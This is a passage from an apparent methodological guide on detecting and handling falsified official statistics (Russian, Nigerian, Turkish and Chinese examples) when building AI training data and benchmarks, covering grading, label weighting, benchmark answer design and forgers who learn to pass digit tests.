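Ratings are still useful for interpreting a failed test. Honest error explains many failures at statistics offices that are short of staff and money, but fewer at well-run offices, so a failure there deserves more suspicion.

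A single grade for a country doesn't work. Russia's statistics, for example, would fall into three of the four grades in this table.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example | As a training label | As a benchmark answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Independent records agree, or nobody gains | Russia's total deaths in 2020 | Use as it is | Use, with source and date |
| Weak | No sign of intent, but an old or thin method | Nigeria's GDP before its 2014 revision | Use the latest revision | Allow a wide margin |
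| Disputed | An incentive, and a serious outside estimate that disagrees | Russia's wartime GDP | Reduce its weight, or train on each version | Name the source in the question |
| False | An admission, an audit, or several independent kinds of evidence | Russia's daily COVID-19 toll | Replace | Use the independent figure |

### Step 6: decide what to do with the figure

Dropping every flagged series is the simplest response but often the worst. Suppose 300 of the 950 honest series come from poor countries, where patchy records push the false-alarm rate up to 20 per cent. The test then wrongly flags 60 of those series and 35 of the other 650. Dropping them would remove a fifth of the honest data on poor countries but only about a twentieth of the rest.

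Poor countries have little data to spare. Prinsloo and Stacy report that in nearly six out of ten low- and middle-income economies the latest poverty survey is over five years old. When a series is dropped, users also tend to fill the gap with a projection. In Nigeria the projection was 17 per cent below the survey, a larger error than per-child payments introduced into vaccination counts. Dropping a series makes sense when the evidence of falsification is strong and no substitute exists.

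Giving doubtful labels less weight in training helps only if the inputs don't identify the governments that reported them. Suppose half of the governments with a given set of inputs report honestly and half add 0.7 points. A model trained with equal weights learns to add the average, 0.35 points. If the doubtful labels count for a quarter as much, it adds (0.25 × 0.7)/1.25, or 0.14 points. But if the inputs identify the governments, as a country code does, the model learns to add the full 0.7 points for those that inflate their figures, at any weight above zero. Anyone who reduces the weights should therefore remove such inputs too.

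Annotation stores a warning in the same record as the number and doesn't reduce the dataset's coverage. The World Bank instead describes pauses in publication and changes of currency in Ethiopia and Venezuela in special notes to its release announcement, so a program that downloads only the figures won't retrieve them.

When a statistic is disputed, it is better for a benchmark question to ask what the state institute reported, or to ask for both the official and independent figures and score them separately. A question about Turkish inflation in the year to November 2026 could instead accept either the official 30 per cent or the independent group's 45. This is fair to models that learned either figure, but it makes the question easier and rewards models that can't identify the dispute. Accepting everything from 30 to 45 would be worse, because a vague guess would pass. Where the evidence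 of falsification is strong, a question about the actual value should accept only the independent figure, because accepting the official one would reward repeating a false number.

### Producers who learn to pass the tests

Every test in step 3 is public, so a careful falsifier can prepare for it. Barabesi and colleagues simulated this with 500 values per simulation and tests with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The ordinary first-digit test caught only about 1 per cent of the forgeries with realistic first digits. Their best combined test caught between 8 and more than 99 per cent, depending on how the forger invented the rest of each number.

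If this happened to the test in the example above, its catch rate would fall from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. It would then flag 5 false series and 95 honest ones, so only 5 per cent of its flags would be right, the same as picking series at random. The builder would see 100 flags instead of 125 and might not notice the change. Rerunning the test now and then on series that an audit has recently exposed would reveal the problem, if there are enough of them.

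Language models make it easier to prepare convincing false figures. *TAB-AUDIT*, a 2026 paper on invented tables in scientific articles, notes that the older checks on digits and arithmetic were not designed for papers that a model writes from start to finish. A finance ministry could likewise ask a model for a budget table that adds up, follows Benford's law and has a believable amount of noise.

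Agreement with other people's records is much harder to fake, since the falsifier would also have to alter customs data abroad, families' answers to interviewers or the brightness of a city at night. Some of those records don't exist yet when the false figure comes out. Chinese cities that lowered their PM10 readings in 2011 could not have known what the same stations would report once the central government automated them. This is another reason for builders to keep every version of a figure with its release date, as in step 1, so that others can check it years later against newer evidence.
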